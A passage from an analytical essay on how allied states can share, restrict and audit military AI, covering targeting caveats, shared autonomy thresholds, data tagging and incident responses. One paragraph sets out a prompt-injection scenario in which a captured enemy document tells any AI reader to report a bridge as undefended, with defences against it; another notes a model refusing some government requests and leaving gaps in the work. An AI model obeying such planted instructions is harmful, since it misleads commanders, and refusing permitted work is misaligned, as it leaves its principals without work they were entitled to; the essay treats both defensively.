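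| Firing | Kills someone before anybody can step in | Refuse | C's own rules would allow the same weapon in that setting, such as a ship's gun against incoming missiles |

The United States and Singapore agreed in 2019 to work together on AI for national security, but to focus on humanitarian assistance and disaster relief, according to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*. Such a narrow agreement is easier to defend at home, and each military still learns how the other handles data.

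Firing weapons is the hardest function to share. Oktenli describes three allies on one network. The first requires a person to authorise each attack, the second lets a weapon attack by itself inside an area approved in advance, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence. The weapon acts before anyone can work out whose rule applies, so the strictest ally may learn afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbid. Oktenli proposes that the shared system follow the strictest threshold any participant has declared.

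Requiring human approval is a sound default for attacks on ground targets. In a shared missile defence, however, one country's demand for approval could hold back the interceptors that protect everyone, and people could die. Partners could agree on an exception for incoming missiles and keep the requirement for everything else.

### Does AI make coalitions harder to run?

Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI will worsen two old problems of alliances, sharing the work and making decisions together. States that adopt military AI early may end up doing most of the fighting while the others fall behind. Something similar happened in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons, so a few allies had to carry out the campaign.

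Data is another obstacle. Allies usually share finished reports, which hide how they obtained the information, but a detector needs many raw images. Governments also fear that a partner will misuse what they send. Turkey, for example, may have attacked Kurdish forces using intelligence that partners shared for the fight against Islamic State. Faster combat also leaves allies less time to bargain. They trust AI to different degrees, too. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 43% of people in Turkey said they trusted it, compared with 21% in Canada.

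These arguments have opposite effects on the worked example. If armies can't fight well without AI, an ally that refuses it contributes less, and 40 understates the loss from refusing. If AI also leaves allies too little time to consult one another, integrating will cause more than the example's 0.30 incidents.

Lin-Greenberg wrote in 2020, before any coalition had used such software on a large scale, and reasoned mostly from alliance theory and earlier technologies. His division between states with and without AI now looks less fixed, since NATO and Poland have both bought a system they did not develop. But a country can buy the software without having the staff to check it, so the gap may now be in states' ability to find its errors.

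Lin-Greenberg's history of NATO offers some hope that allies can adapt to having less time to make decisions. In 1978 NATO's analysts cut their estimate of how long the Soviet bloc needed to prepare an invasion from 30 days to 14, which left allied governments four days instead of a week to decide on a response. NATO then gave its senior commanders more authority in advance and held more exercises. It later considered letting lower-level commanders launch interceptors against missiles without seeking approval. Lin-Greenberg recommends similar arrangements for AI, but admits that junior commanders may then use force in ways their governments did not want.

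### Does engagement raise a partner's standards?

C's decision may also change how A behaves. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) argues for working closely with partners, starting with joint tests. The United States has agreements with 11 countries that let them pay to use one another's testing facilities. Early successes in joint testing could build the trust needed for more ambitious projects. The AI Partnership for Defense, an American-led forum, grew from 13 countries in September 2020 to 16 by the following June, according to The National Interest, but more members and meetings do not show that any country's testing improved.

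Critics of this approach think acceptance rewards weak standards. If A gets full access with a badly tested detector, it has little reason to pay for better tests.

Nobody seems to have measured either effect for military AI. The closest evidence comes from American training and aid, and it gives little support to engagement without conditions. The United States spent almost $15 billion training more than 2.3 million foreign military students between 1999 and 2016 (Joyce 2022, *Rethinking How the United States Trains Foreign Militaries*). Joyce surveyed Liberian soldiers and found that those with the most American training in human rights and civilian control supported these values most strongly, but the effect faded quickly in soldiers with less training. *School of influence* (2024), which used global data and a separate Latin American sample, found that human rights training improved the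 conduct of security forces only in very limited cases.

Yemen is a discouraging example. Between 2015 and 2021 the Pentagon handled at least $54.6 billion in military support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mostly equipment and services that the two countries bought. It also advised them on reducing civilian harm. In *Yemen* (2022), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, recommended that the Pentagon fully assess whether this advice had helped. Pentagon officials later said that the Saudi command had become better at planning strikes and investigating alleged violations. But the recommendation was still open in March 2026, when officials said they had had to shift priorities.

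American officials had also given the Saudis a list of places not to bomb. According to a former official cited in Devex's *USAID tried and failed to convince Saudi Arabia not to strike civilian*, the Saudis tended to treat all other places as acceptable targets, so the Americans kept adding to the list. If C gave A a list of conditions in which the detector fails, A might likewise assume that C approved of using it in all other conditions.

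Aid seems to work better with conditions than without them. According to a 2018 review from NDU Press, Ladwig studied American support for governments fighting insurgencies and found that these governments almost always complied when aid depended on a policy change, and never when the United States gave it unconditionally. Joyce agrees that conditions have the better record, but warns that they can backfire if a weak partner collapses or turns to China or Russia. DAWN, a campaign group, argues in *Conditionality a Broken Tool for Reform in the Middle East* that conditions have failed and that support for abusive governments should end altogether.

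The findings disagree partly because they concern different partners. A government that might lose a civil war without American help has to take American demands seriously, while a rich country buying arms can go to another supplier. *Smart Conditions* (Dalton, 2016) treats leverage as depending on how vulnerable each side is, which fits both findings.

A partner's software should be easier to influence than its soldiers' values. C can tell A that A's labels will not appear on C's map until A's detector passes a test in snow, and both sides can see whether it passes. A also benefits from this, because it wants to hit real launchers. C will probably have less success asking A to approve fewer targets an hour, since A may think speed keeps its soldiers alive.

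None of this gives a small ally much influence over the strongest member of a coalition. Europeans assumed that American policy would stay within the principles NATO had agreed on, according to ICDS (2026), but the second Trump administration abandoned many of the concerns behind those principles.

The possible gain is also too small to justify much extra danger now. Suppose restricted access gives A a 40% chance of improving its detector so much that C would lose only 10 units next year by integrating, instead of the 18 it loses by restricting. The expected gain is 3.2 units, or 40% of the 8-unit difference. C should offer A a clear route to more access but should not integrate early in the hope that A will improve.

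### Abandonment and entrapment

A government may know that restricting is the safer choice and still be afraid to do it. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described how allies fear both abandonment, in which an ally leaves or withholds its support, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict over interests they share only partly or not at all. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. If C connects everything to A, it looks loyal, but A may become bolder and C's data may help to start a fight that C did not want. If C holds back, A may wonder whether C would support it in a war.

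According to *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026), weak states are more exposed than strong ones both to being drawn into an ally's war and to losing the ally's support. A strong state can refuse to join the war and can usually manage without the ally, but a weak one often can't do either. Dependence on an ally's technology adds to this exposure. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington decides which NATO members may use the AI models most capable of cyberattacks.

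Dependence on a partner can change the decision in the worked example. Suppose C relies on A for its defence, so the loss from refusing is 200 units instead of 40. Suppose A also sees even a restriction as disloyal, which raises the loss from restricting from 10 to 25. The total loss is then 30 for integrating, 33 for restricting and 203 for refusing. C would integrate the same detector that a more independent country would restrict, although C's soldiers and civilians face the same errors.

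*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948 and found only five possible cases of entrapment, where alliances drew the United States in, and none was clear-cut. In at least four other cases, allies held it back. The debate reopened after Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and American forces joined in. Some scholars said Israel had dragged the United States into the war, according to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025).

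Beckley's evidence is reassuring mainly for the United States. He studied the country best able to say no, and he says it avoided entanglement partly through loopholes in its treaties and by shirking commitments. A small host country has fewer ways to avoid it. In 2026 Iran retaliated against bases in Gulf states, though those states had not started the war.

Weaker allies have limited their part in coalitions without leaving them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Japan contributed money but no combat troops. Norway used ministerial meetings to scale back its role in the 2011 Libya campaign while staying in the coalition. In both cases, Peh and colleagues see an ally pairing restraint with a visible sign of commitment. C could do this by connecting its radars to the shared warning system on the day it announces that it won't act on A's target nominations. It can also look for other allies with the same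 worry, because A will find it harder to punish five countries than one.

A country that doesn't depend on its partner can be blunter, and so can a weak country that has something its partner needs. Kuwait hosts American air bases, so it can probably ask for more than its size suggests.

In an extreme case, a country may have to consider breaking its promise to defend an ally. Rubin argues that this is justified only if the country reasonably believes that entrapment is imminent and highly likely, and cannot reduce the danger in any other way. Restricting a connection is another way to reduce the danger, so a government should normally try it first.

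### A company connecting a supplier's model

The same procedure works for an insurance company that wants to connect a supplier's language model to its claims system. If the law requires a person to decide certain claims, the company rules out automating those decisions, however much money that would save. It then considers each remaining function separately. It might let the model summarise customers' letters and recommend payments that an employee must approve, but not let it reject claims by itself.

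Suppose each wrongful rejection that ends in court costs the company €200,000. It expects two such cases a year if the model decides alone, which comes to €400,000. If employees check every recommendation, it expects 0.2 cases a year, or €40,000, plus €150,000 in wages. Checking is therefore cheaper by €210,000, and it stays cheaper as long as a court case costs more than about €83,000. The company has two advantages over C: it can test the model on thousands of old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, and it can avoid most of the supplier's errors by refusing the model.

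An insurer may have no more bargaining power than a small ally. A large supplier will probably not change its testing for one insurer, or promise never to update the model without notice. The insurer can still protect itself by building its claims system so that it can switch to another company's model, and by keeping enough trained staff to process claims for a few weeks during the switch.

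## Writing restrictions and building them into the connection

A government that chooses to restrict a partner's AI has to word the restriction so that its own officers, allied commanders and network engineers all understand it the same way. The engineers then have to build as much of it as they can into the connection, because officers who approve hundreds of targets a day will not stop to reread a policy. States already have some practice wording such restrictions from a treaty on a weapon that some allies have banned and others have not.

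### Fighting beside a country that may use a banned weapon

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Members of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions may never use, make, stockpile or transfer them, or help anyone else to do so. The United States has not joined, but many of its NATO allies have. *Interoperability and National Legislation*, a 2012 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that some countries feared during the negotiations that the ban on helping would make ordinary joint operations illegal. A few regarded an exception as critical to their joining, and this exception became Article 21. The Monitor (2011), a research project that tracks the treaty, reported from leaked American cables that the United States also worked to influence the terms, although it did not intend to be bound by them.

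Article 21 lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids. In return, members must tell those partners about their obligations, encourage them to join and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapon. The article then lists four things that it does not authorise a member to do:

- develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions;
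- stockpile or transfer them itself;
- use them itself;
- "expressly request" their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness who set out Canada's position to its parliament explained the last phrase with an example. A Canadian soldier on the ground calls for air support without naming a weapon. When the aircraft arrives, the pilot tells the soldier what it is carrying and asks for permission to drop it. If it is carrying cluster bombs, the soldier's "yes" is an express request, but the other country chose the weapon when it loaded the aircraft. Artillery raises the same problem, because a soldier who sees the first round land and sends corrected coordinates knows what the next round will be.

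Members disagree about whether the four items are a complete list. Canada treats them as complete. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that Article 21 permits "mere participation" and leaves the ban on deliberate help fully in force. The ICRC wants governments to read the exception very narrowly. The three readings lead to different instructions for soldiers:

| Act | If the list is complete (Canada) | ICRC | Human Rights Watch |
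|---|---|---|---|
| Joining an operation in which a partner might use cluster munitions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Helping to plan their use | Allowed | Not among its examples | Forbidden |
| Training a partner's crews to use them | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Transporting them for a partner | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Approving a strike after learning that the aircraft carries them | Allowed | Probably forbidden, as a specific request | Probably forbidden, as a request |
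| Asking for them when the choice is entirely one's own | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Another witness in Canada read out a compromise, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Under it, soldiers could call in a partner's strike without a guarantee about the weapon, as long as they did not exercise effective control over the tactical decisions that followed.

National laws differ too. In New Zealand, a member of the armed forces does not commit an offence "merely by engaging" in operations with a country outside the treaty. Ireland's exception is meant for help that is unintended or only remotely connected to the weapon's use. During the debate on Canada's law, an MP asked whether any ally also let senior officers authorise or even order a country outside the treaty to use cluster munitions, according to openparliament.ca.

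The text of Article 21 gives some support to both readings. It allows joint operations "notwithstanding" the general ban, a word that would add little if every kind of help stayed forbidden. But it also requires governments to make their best efforts to discourage the use of cluster munitions, which they can hardly do while training another country's crews to use them. By 2011 at least 13 countries, including Belgium and Norway, had rejected the idea that Article 21 is an exception to the ban on helping or expressed a similar view (Human Rights Watch, 2011). A decade later, a small number of member countries cited the article as a reason not to condemn all use of the weapon, and Human Rights Watch (2021) urged them to reconsider. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords was still asking whether the British government could be certain of its reading, according to Westminster Brief's *Cluster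 Munitions Convention*.

Storage has also caused trouble. In 2024 a US Army spokesperson confirmed to a German television programme that US cluster shells had travelled from a base at Miesau across Germany and Poland to Ukraine, although German law forbids moving cluster munitions through the country. The defence minister and other officials told the programme they could not confirm whether the shells had been there. A host government cannot enforce a ban if it doesn't know what its partner keeps on a base, and software is much easier to overlook than artillery shells.

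An AI caveat that copied the words "exclusive control" would be almost useless. In the strike on the truck, A's detector, B's platform and C's officer all affect the choice of target, so no country controls it exclusively. It would be better to name the acts that C forbids, and the treaty banning antipersonnel mines offers a good model. Human Rights Watch (2010) reported that many members of the treaty agreed that in joint operations they may not plan for the use of mines, accept orders to use them, request them, train others to use them, or provide security, storage or transport for them. They also agreed not to "knowingly derive military benefit" from another country's mines. This promise would be the hardest to keep with AI, since C would benefit from A's autonomous weapons just by driving down a road they had cleared.

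### Drafting a caveat for A's detector

Suppose C has tested A's detector on 300 harmless local vehicles without a false alarm. That is enough for C to display the detector's labels on C's map for analysts to check. C's caveat might then read as follows:

| Element | Draft wording | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Function | C's forces may use labels from version 4.2 of A's vehicle detector to warn troops and point cameras. A label alone is never a reason to attack. | Officers gradually treat a warning tool as a targeting tool |
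| Place | This permission applies in the northern sector on the attached map, outside towns. | Forces move and take the permission with them |
| Time | It applies by day and night, except when there is snow on the ground. | Analysts rely on the detector in conditions that C has not tested |
| Target type | Analysts may follow up labels for rocket launchers and armoured vehicles, but not for people. | A supplier adds a new category and officers start using it |
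| Human decision | Before any attack, an analyst from C must identify the target in video less than ten minutes old, and an officer from C must approve the attack. | Someone approves a symbol on a map |
| C's data | Partners may use C's video, and anything they derive from it, to warn and protect coalition forces. They may use it to select a target only if a person decides on that particular target. | C's video guides a weapon that C's own rules forbid |
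| Expiry | This permission ends after 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the detector. | An old test result covers new software |

C should add a sentence barring its forces from using the detector in any way the caveat doesn't mention, which would settle the argument that Article 21 left open.

The draft grants permissions instead of listing bans because C's forces have to stop when a permission expires, whereas when a ban expires, everything it prohibited becomes allowed. If the staff forget to renew a permission, the forces lose a useful tool for a few days. For the same reason, C's red-card holder should be able to tighten the caveat immediately, but only a minister should be able to loosen it.

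C can test the caveat's wording on a few cases before sending it. In the truck strike, C's analyst would need A's video as well as the label. If the link cannot carry video, the caveat amounts to a refusal, and C should either pay for a better link or state openly that it is refusing.

A case like the Canadian soldier's is harder. Suppose a patrol from C is under fire and asks A for help, and A sends a drone that chooses its own targets. The draft doesn't cover this, and C's government probably doesn't want the patrol to turn the drone away. The draft could add that troops under attack may accept whatever support arrives, but may not ask for a weapon that chooses its own targets, and must tell A about any civilians they can see.

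The clause on C's data restricts A and B, so C needs their agreement. *Civilian Protection in Partnered Conflicts* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and colleagues, 2018) describes conditions that a state may set before it releases intelligence. The state can ask the recipient to protect civilians better than the law requires, to train its forces regularly in the laws of war, and to let the provider scrutinise operations based on the intelligence. C should press hardest for the right to scrutinise, because it lets C check whether A is keeping its other promises.

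"Anything they derive from it" is the most awkward phrase in the draft. The American command in the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, according to CSIS. If B's platform draws on C's video for every recommendation, C's restriction applies to all of them. B could have the software recalculate each recommendation without C's video. If the same target comes up, B can act on the remaining evidence. Otherwise, C's restriction applies. This works for software but not for analysts who have already watched the video, because they can't forget it.

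### Oktenli's proposal for shared thresholds

C's caveat does not settle what a shared autonomous system should do when A and B have different rules. Oktenli proposed a procedure for this in August 2026:

1. Before the system enters service, each state declares its authority threshold in a form that software can read.
2. The system applies the most restrictive threshold that any participant has declared.
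3. It records which threshold it applied at the moment of action.
4. The partners rehearse disagreements over thresholds in their exercises.

Oktenli argues that the coalition commander cannot be relied on to settle such disagreements as they arise, because militaries spread an attack across several autonomous systems so that it runs faster than a commander can decide, whereas NATO's targeting procedure requires a decision at each phase. He adds that blame for a disputed strike could fall on the state that fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold, and that nobody has decided in advance which of them would be responsible.

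The declaration would be useful even if the partners built nothing else. Because "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to enter into a settings file, the United States would have to state what a person must see and decide before a particular weapon fires in a particular area. If a government couldn't fill in a field, its partners would learn before the operation that it hadn't yet made that decision. In Afghanistan, partners often discovered undeclared caveats only during operations.

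Governments have good reason to hesitate, however, because an enemy who obtained the declarations would know where the coalition will not shoot and could park its launchers there. The partners could reduce this danger by keeping each country's rules on its own server. The shared system would send a description of the proposed attack and receive only a yes or a no. Someone with access could still work out the rules by sending enough queries, so each country should limit and monitor them. If a server doesn't reply to a query about an attack on a ground target, the system should treat the silence as a no.

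Approval by the software should mean only that an attack breaks none of the rules a state has declared. The software can check the attack's location, time and type of target, but an officer still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

The record should contain every state's answer, the version of its rules and the name of anyone who overrode a refusal. It would show what each state had agreed to, but it would not settle who is legally responsible, since several states can be responsible for the same strike. Rehearsal organisers should choose cases in which the rules conflict and watch for officers who work around a refusal, for instance by describing an attack as self-defence.

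### When no rule is the strictest

Oktenli's default works well when the rules differ only in degree. If A requires one minute of review and C requires ten, ten minutes satisfies both. But many rules differ in kind, as when A forbids attacks in towns, B forbids attacks at night, and C requires a person to approve each target.

| Proposed attack | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, noon, a person approves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
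| Town, noon, a person approves | No | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| Desert, midnight, a person approves | Yes | No | Yes | Stop |
| Desert, noon, automatic | Yes | Yes | No | Stop |

None of these countries is the strictest. If the system picked one country's rule and ignored the others, it would let through two of the three attacks that it should stop. It has to check every contributing state's rules and take only the actions that all of them permit. If *P*<sub>A</sub>, *P*<sub>B</sub> and *P*<sub>C</sub> are the sets of actions that the three states permit, the system may act only within

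*P*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>B</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>C</sub>

This set can shrink quickly as more states contribute. If each of *n* states excludes a proportion *q* of possible actions, independently of the others, the proportion left is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Contributing states | Each excludes 5% | Each excludes 10% | Each excludes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
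| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 32 | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |

If ten states each rule out a tenth of the coalition's possible actions, and their restrictions are independent, together they rule out almost two-thirds. Real restrictions are not independent. The coalition keeps 90% of its options if all ten states exclude the same actions, such as attacks near hospitals, and none if each state excludes a different tenth. Planners should run the declared rules against a few hundred realistic cases to see which of these their own coalition is closer to.

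They can also keep the number of contributing states small. Suppose nine countries can form three separate teams of three, any of which could carry out the strike. Under the same assumptions, each team permits 73% of actions, and at least one team permits a given action about 98% of the time. But the software could learn to send every doubtful strike to the most permissive team. An ally that refused to take part in a strike may still face retaliation for it, so the record should also show how often one team's refusal led to another team's attack.

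Software can't resolve some conflicts. If A's law requires it to keep the video of a strike for ten years and C's law requires everyone to delete it after one year, no action satisfies both. Lawyers have to settle such conflicts before the countries connect their systems.

### Exceptions for incoming drones

Choosing the strictest rule is a mistake when it keeps the system from protecting people in time. If a drone is 12 seconds from hitting a barracks and the rule requires a human approval that takes 20 seconds, the drone will hit before the officer has finished.

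Partners can work out in advance where human approval is possible. The drone has to be far enough away when the system detects it to leave time for both the approval and the shot:

distance = speed × (approval time + time to fire and hit)

If approval takes 20 seconds and the shot takes five, a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 1,250 metres in that time. The drone that is 12 seconds away is only 600 metres from the barracks. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover 7.5 kilometres in the same 25 seconds. These speeds and times are illustrative.

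The partners could cut the approval to five seconds, which would just fit, but an officer who glances at a screen for five seconds is hardly deciding anything. It makes more sense to move the decision earlier. The exception might read:

> The base's guns may fire without individual approval at uncrewed aircraft that are within 1,250 metres of the base and flying towards it. An officer must first switch on automatic fire and must be able to stop it at any time. The guns may not fire into the corridor for friendly aircraft. This exception does not cover launchers or people on the ground.

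The last sentence is important because people can interpret "defence" broadly. One of the allies in Oktenli's example treats an autonomous attack as routine self-defence, and an officer could use the same word for bombing a launcher before it fires.

The corridor is necessary because the software may misidentify an approaching aircraft, as happened when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. A speed limit in the exception would protect a passing fighter but not a helicopter, which can fly as slowly as a drone.

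Pressure for such exceptions will grow. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who is in charge of AI in NATO's Maven task force, told AFCEA that machines must talk directly to each other and that people can get involved only "when they have to". That is hard to dispute for incoming missiles, but allies should write down where the exception ends, or it will gradually expand to cover whatever the machines can do.

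### Labels that stay with the data

Software cannot enforce a caveat on a picture without a record of where the picture came from. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, told a conference in May 2026 that sharing becomes much more complicated once AI has processed the data. The allies then have to ask whose model produced the result and in what context, and what training data, assumptions and confidence threshold it used (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*).

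Each label from A's detector should include those answers, the time of the video and the name of anyone who checked it. C should be careful with the confidence figure. A score of 90% may mean different things in A's software and B's, and C can't tell from either score how often the labels are right in its own sector. The share of correct results in local tests would help the officer more than the model's own score.

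Lynch also wants commercial and national partners across NATO to use one common AI model and interface. This would make labels easier to compare, but every ally would then share the model's faults.

NATO's version of Maven already enforces one kind of caveat. If a country supplies a commercial image and tags it "not for targeting", Lubecke can put a tag in the image's metadata that keeps it out of the targeting workflows, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". This improves on an instruction in an email. But NATO personnel build the rules into the system, so C should check that they have understood its caveat. It could submit 300 harmless test images with the tag and see whether any turn up in a targeting workflow. If none do, C can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such images is below about 1%.

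The tag also has to stay with information taken from the image. An analyst might see a launcher in a tagged picture and type its coordinates into a new file, or a language model might mention the launcher in a summary. Lubecke warns that language models processing large datasets can compromise countries' control of their data without safeguards. A summary should therefore carry the strictest tag of each kind from its source documents.

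Tags may stop working when data moves from one platform to another. France has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, and the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, according to AFCEA. If allies end up with several platforms, a tag such as "not for targeting" must mean the same thing in all of them. NATO has experience with this kind of work, having written hundreds of agreements on common standards, including some for data formats.

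### Why allies still wait for information

Maven's disclosure tool helps staff decide what an ally may see. CSIS expects that automating even parts of this slow process could get intelligence to allies considerably faster.

If the software releases a secret by mistake, somebody in B will get into trouble, but if it wrongly removes a report of civilians near the truck, neither C's officer nor anyone else will know until after the strike. B's staff will therefore be tempted to set the software to withhold whenever there is doubt. C should ask B to have the software mark every gap, for example "one report withheld, concerning civilians". C should also ask B to agree beforehand to release any warning about civilians near a target, with the details that would identify the source removed.

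Faster software will not help much unless the rules change. Lynch said NATO's 32 members currently share commercial data through "exceptions and workarounds". He wants new policies on data use, classification guides, contract frameworks and rules on release.

NATO countries generally keep control over the release of information they supply, so a target file that combines data from five countries may need five approvals. If each of the 32 members had its own rule for every other member, the alliance would have 992 rules.

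Lewis and colleagues note that declassification sometimes takes so long that the information is no longer relevant when the partner receives it. In Afghanistan, the United States often asked allies to carry out a mission but could not tell them why, so their governments could not weigh the risks. An ally in that position cannot meet a caveat that requires its analyst to see the evidence.

Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, made a similar complaint about air defence in November 2025. He argued that the allies have enough sensors to track many threats, but that the data is held in national systems that can't exchange it in real time. "This is not a technical problem," he said, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025).

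The rules help prevent leaks, which become more likely with every additional reader, and a leaked image can reveal what a satellite can see. The better solution is to decide in advance which kinds of information partners will need within minutes. Warnings of incoming missiles and the positions of civilians near a target are good candidates because they lose their value fastest.

### Limiting what crosses the connection

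Access controls determine what each person can open once the networks are connected. Lubecke criticises databases that rely on perimeter security, because anyone who gets past the perimeter can reach everything. Colonel David says NATO's Maven instead checks each user's identity and need to know. Maven has more than 10,000 users, so C should ask who removes a person's access when they change jobs.

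C can also restrict which way data travels. It could receive B's map over a read-only link and send its aircraft data over a separate one-way link. An intruder in B's platform could then read what C sends but could not use either link to enter C's systems. C could give away less by sending "available within 20 minutes" instead of an aircraft's exact position and fuel. One-way links don't stop false information, so a false report of a rocket launcher would still reach C.

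Language models need an extra precaution because they do not reliably distinguish text to summarise from instructions to follow. Suppose an enemy leaves a document for A's soldiers to capture, and it contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to report a bridge as undefended. A scans the document in good faith, B's language model summarises it, and C's officer reads that the bridge is undefended. According to CSIS, Maven's tools let users analyse uploaded documents and let AI assistants work with detections from outside software, so such material could enter in several ways.

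C and B should therefore treat everything from a partner as untrusted input, however much they trust the partner. Filters catch only some hidden instructions, so it is safer to limit what the model can do after reading one. A model that reads partner documents should not be able to release a file, change a tag or put a target on a list. It should fill in fixed fields, such as the place, the time and the type of object, and link each one to the original passage so that an analyst can check it. A second program, which never sees the partner's text, can then pass the fields on.

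### Checking again before firing

All of these controls can fail, so C should check a target once more just before releasing a weapon. Software can handle the checks that need no judgment. In under a second, it can confirm that the label is recent, that nobody has changed the detector, that C's caveat is still in force and that no friendly unit has reported a position nearby. The officer can then spend the available time on the video, ideally from one of C's own cameras.

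Physical separation protects C's forces even when the software is wrong. If A uses drones that choose their own targets, the partners can give them a block of airspace and the ground beneath it, and keep everyone else out. The block needs a margin around it because positions on a shared map are always slightly old. Suppose C's aircraft fly at 250 metres a second, A's drones fly at 50, and the map updates every ten seconds. An aircraft and a drone heading towards each other can close (250 + 50) × 10 = 3,000 metres between updates, so the margin should be at least three kilometres. It should be larger where an enemy jams satellite navigation, since a drone without an accurate position may leave its block.

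C also needs to be able to work with the connection switched off. According to research published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, people already risk losing their skills as they hand more tasks to machines. C's staff could spend one day a month planning with their own sensors, radios and maps, and count how many targets they can properly check in a day. If they can check only 30, C should tell the coalition commander now, because a commander who has only seen them work with Maven may expect 300.

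## Handling incidents and disputes, and leaving the arrangement

Tests and restrictions make a mistaken strike less likely, but C should still plan with A and B how to respond to one while the three are on good terms. After a bomb has killed a family, each government will face questions from its parliament and press, and A may be reluctant to hand over its records.

### What to agree before the first incident

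A should tell C at least two weeks before changing the detector, so that C can rerun its stored images. In an emergency, A could install the change immediately and tell C within the hour, and C would ignore the detector's labels until it had retested. A needs its supplier to promise the same notice, because otherwise A may not be able to warn C in time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a sensible procedure the Pentagon had for Claude. Anthropic could not update a model already in use. It had to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested before anyone used it in operations.

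Partners should also report errors that hurt nobody. If they report only deaths, C will never hear about the wrong labels that analysts caught, which are the best warning of a wrong strike. C might ask for a report within 24 hours whenever a wrong label reaches an officer for approval, a system acts outside its limits, an intruder gets into a network, or a model refuses a task. Refusals matter because they leave gaps in the work. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of its requests.

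After a report, every partner should stop automatic deletion and save the video, the original label, the software version and whatever the approving officer saw on the screen. C should not count on the supplier for copies. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

Each country will run its own investigation, and some are legally required to. The partners can still set up a joint fact-finding team, with a member from each contributing state and the right to interview operators. Nobody should announce a cause before that team has seen the data, because first statements can mislead, as the one about the American jets shot down over Kuwait in 2026 apparently did.

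Victims' families should not have to wait for compensation while three governments argue about the software. The state whose weapon caused the harm could pay first, without admitting that it broke the law, and recover a share from the others later. The shares should depend on facts that are easy to check. For example, State A might owe half if its label was wrong, and the whole amount if it had also changed the detector without notice.

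Any partner's duty officer should be able to halt target nominations immediately, and restarting them should require every partner's consent. But only the base commander should be able to switch off missile defence, because a mistaken halt there could kill everyone in a barracks. The partners should also practise halting, including at night, to check that someone answers the phone.

### Five responses and their triggers

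C should decide in advance how it will respond to problems, and tell A. A is then less likely to take a suspension as an insult, and C will find it harder to put off acting. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Response | What C does | Trigger | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks A for a written explanation within three days | Ten false alarms in a week, a missing log or an unfamiliar version number | An answer that C can check |
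| Added review | Has a second analyst check every label against video | No proper answer, or ten false alarms again the next week | Four normal weeks |
| Suspended function | Stops using A's labels to look for targets, but keeps A's warnings | Fifteen false alarms in a week, a change without notice, or a wrong label that led to a strike | A repair and a new test |
| Suspended data | Stops sending A video, except to warn and protect people | A used C's video in a way that C's caveat forbids, or an intruder got into A's network | Logs that explain what happened, and a fix that C's observer has confirmed |
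| Withdrawal | Disconnects and ends the agreement | A breaks the same condition again after a suspension or refuses to investigate deaths, or C's lawyers conclude that continuing would be illegal | A new agreement |

For the false alarm numbers, we assume that A's detector examines 1,000 harmless vehicles a week in C's sector and wrongly flags 0.5% of them. That makes five false alarms in an average week, but some weeks will have more by chance. The next table gives the probability of reaching each threshold in a given week.

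| False alarms in the week | If the rate is still 0.5% | If it has doubled to 1% | If it has risen to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 3% | 54% | Over 99% |
| 15 or more | 0.02% | 8% | About 90% |

A query takes little effort, so C can tolerate a needless one about every seven months. Because a suspension is more disruptive, its threshold is fifteen false alarms, which chance alone would almost never produce. That threshold would usually miss a doubling of the error rate, so C also needs the lower one for queries. The calculation treats false alarms as independent, but one snowstorm could cause fifteen in an afternoon, so someone should look at what the detector flagged before deciding how long the suspension should last.

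C doesn't have to work through the responses in order. If A's label has already led to a strike on a family's truck, C should suspend the function that day and send its questions afterwards.

Partners rarely announce that they have stopped following a restriction. C can look for signs in the logs and on visits:

- Officers approve targets much faster than they did a month ago.
- Nobody has rejected a recommendation for weeks.
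- More strikes go down as self-defence, which has looser rules.
- A's labels turn up in reports from towns, where C's permission does not apply.
- Staff keep renewing the same temporary exception.
- People with no part in the operation can open C's video.

None of these proves a breach. Faster approvals may only mean that officers have got better at their job, so C should replay a few cases and ask the officers how they decided.

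### The two uses that Anthropic refused

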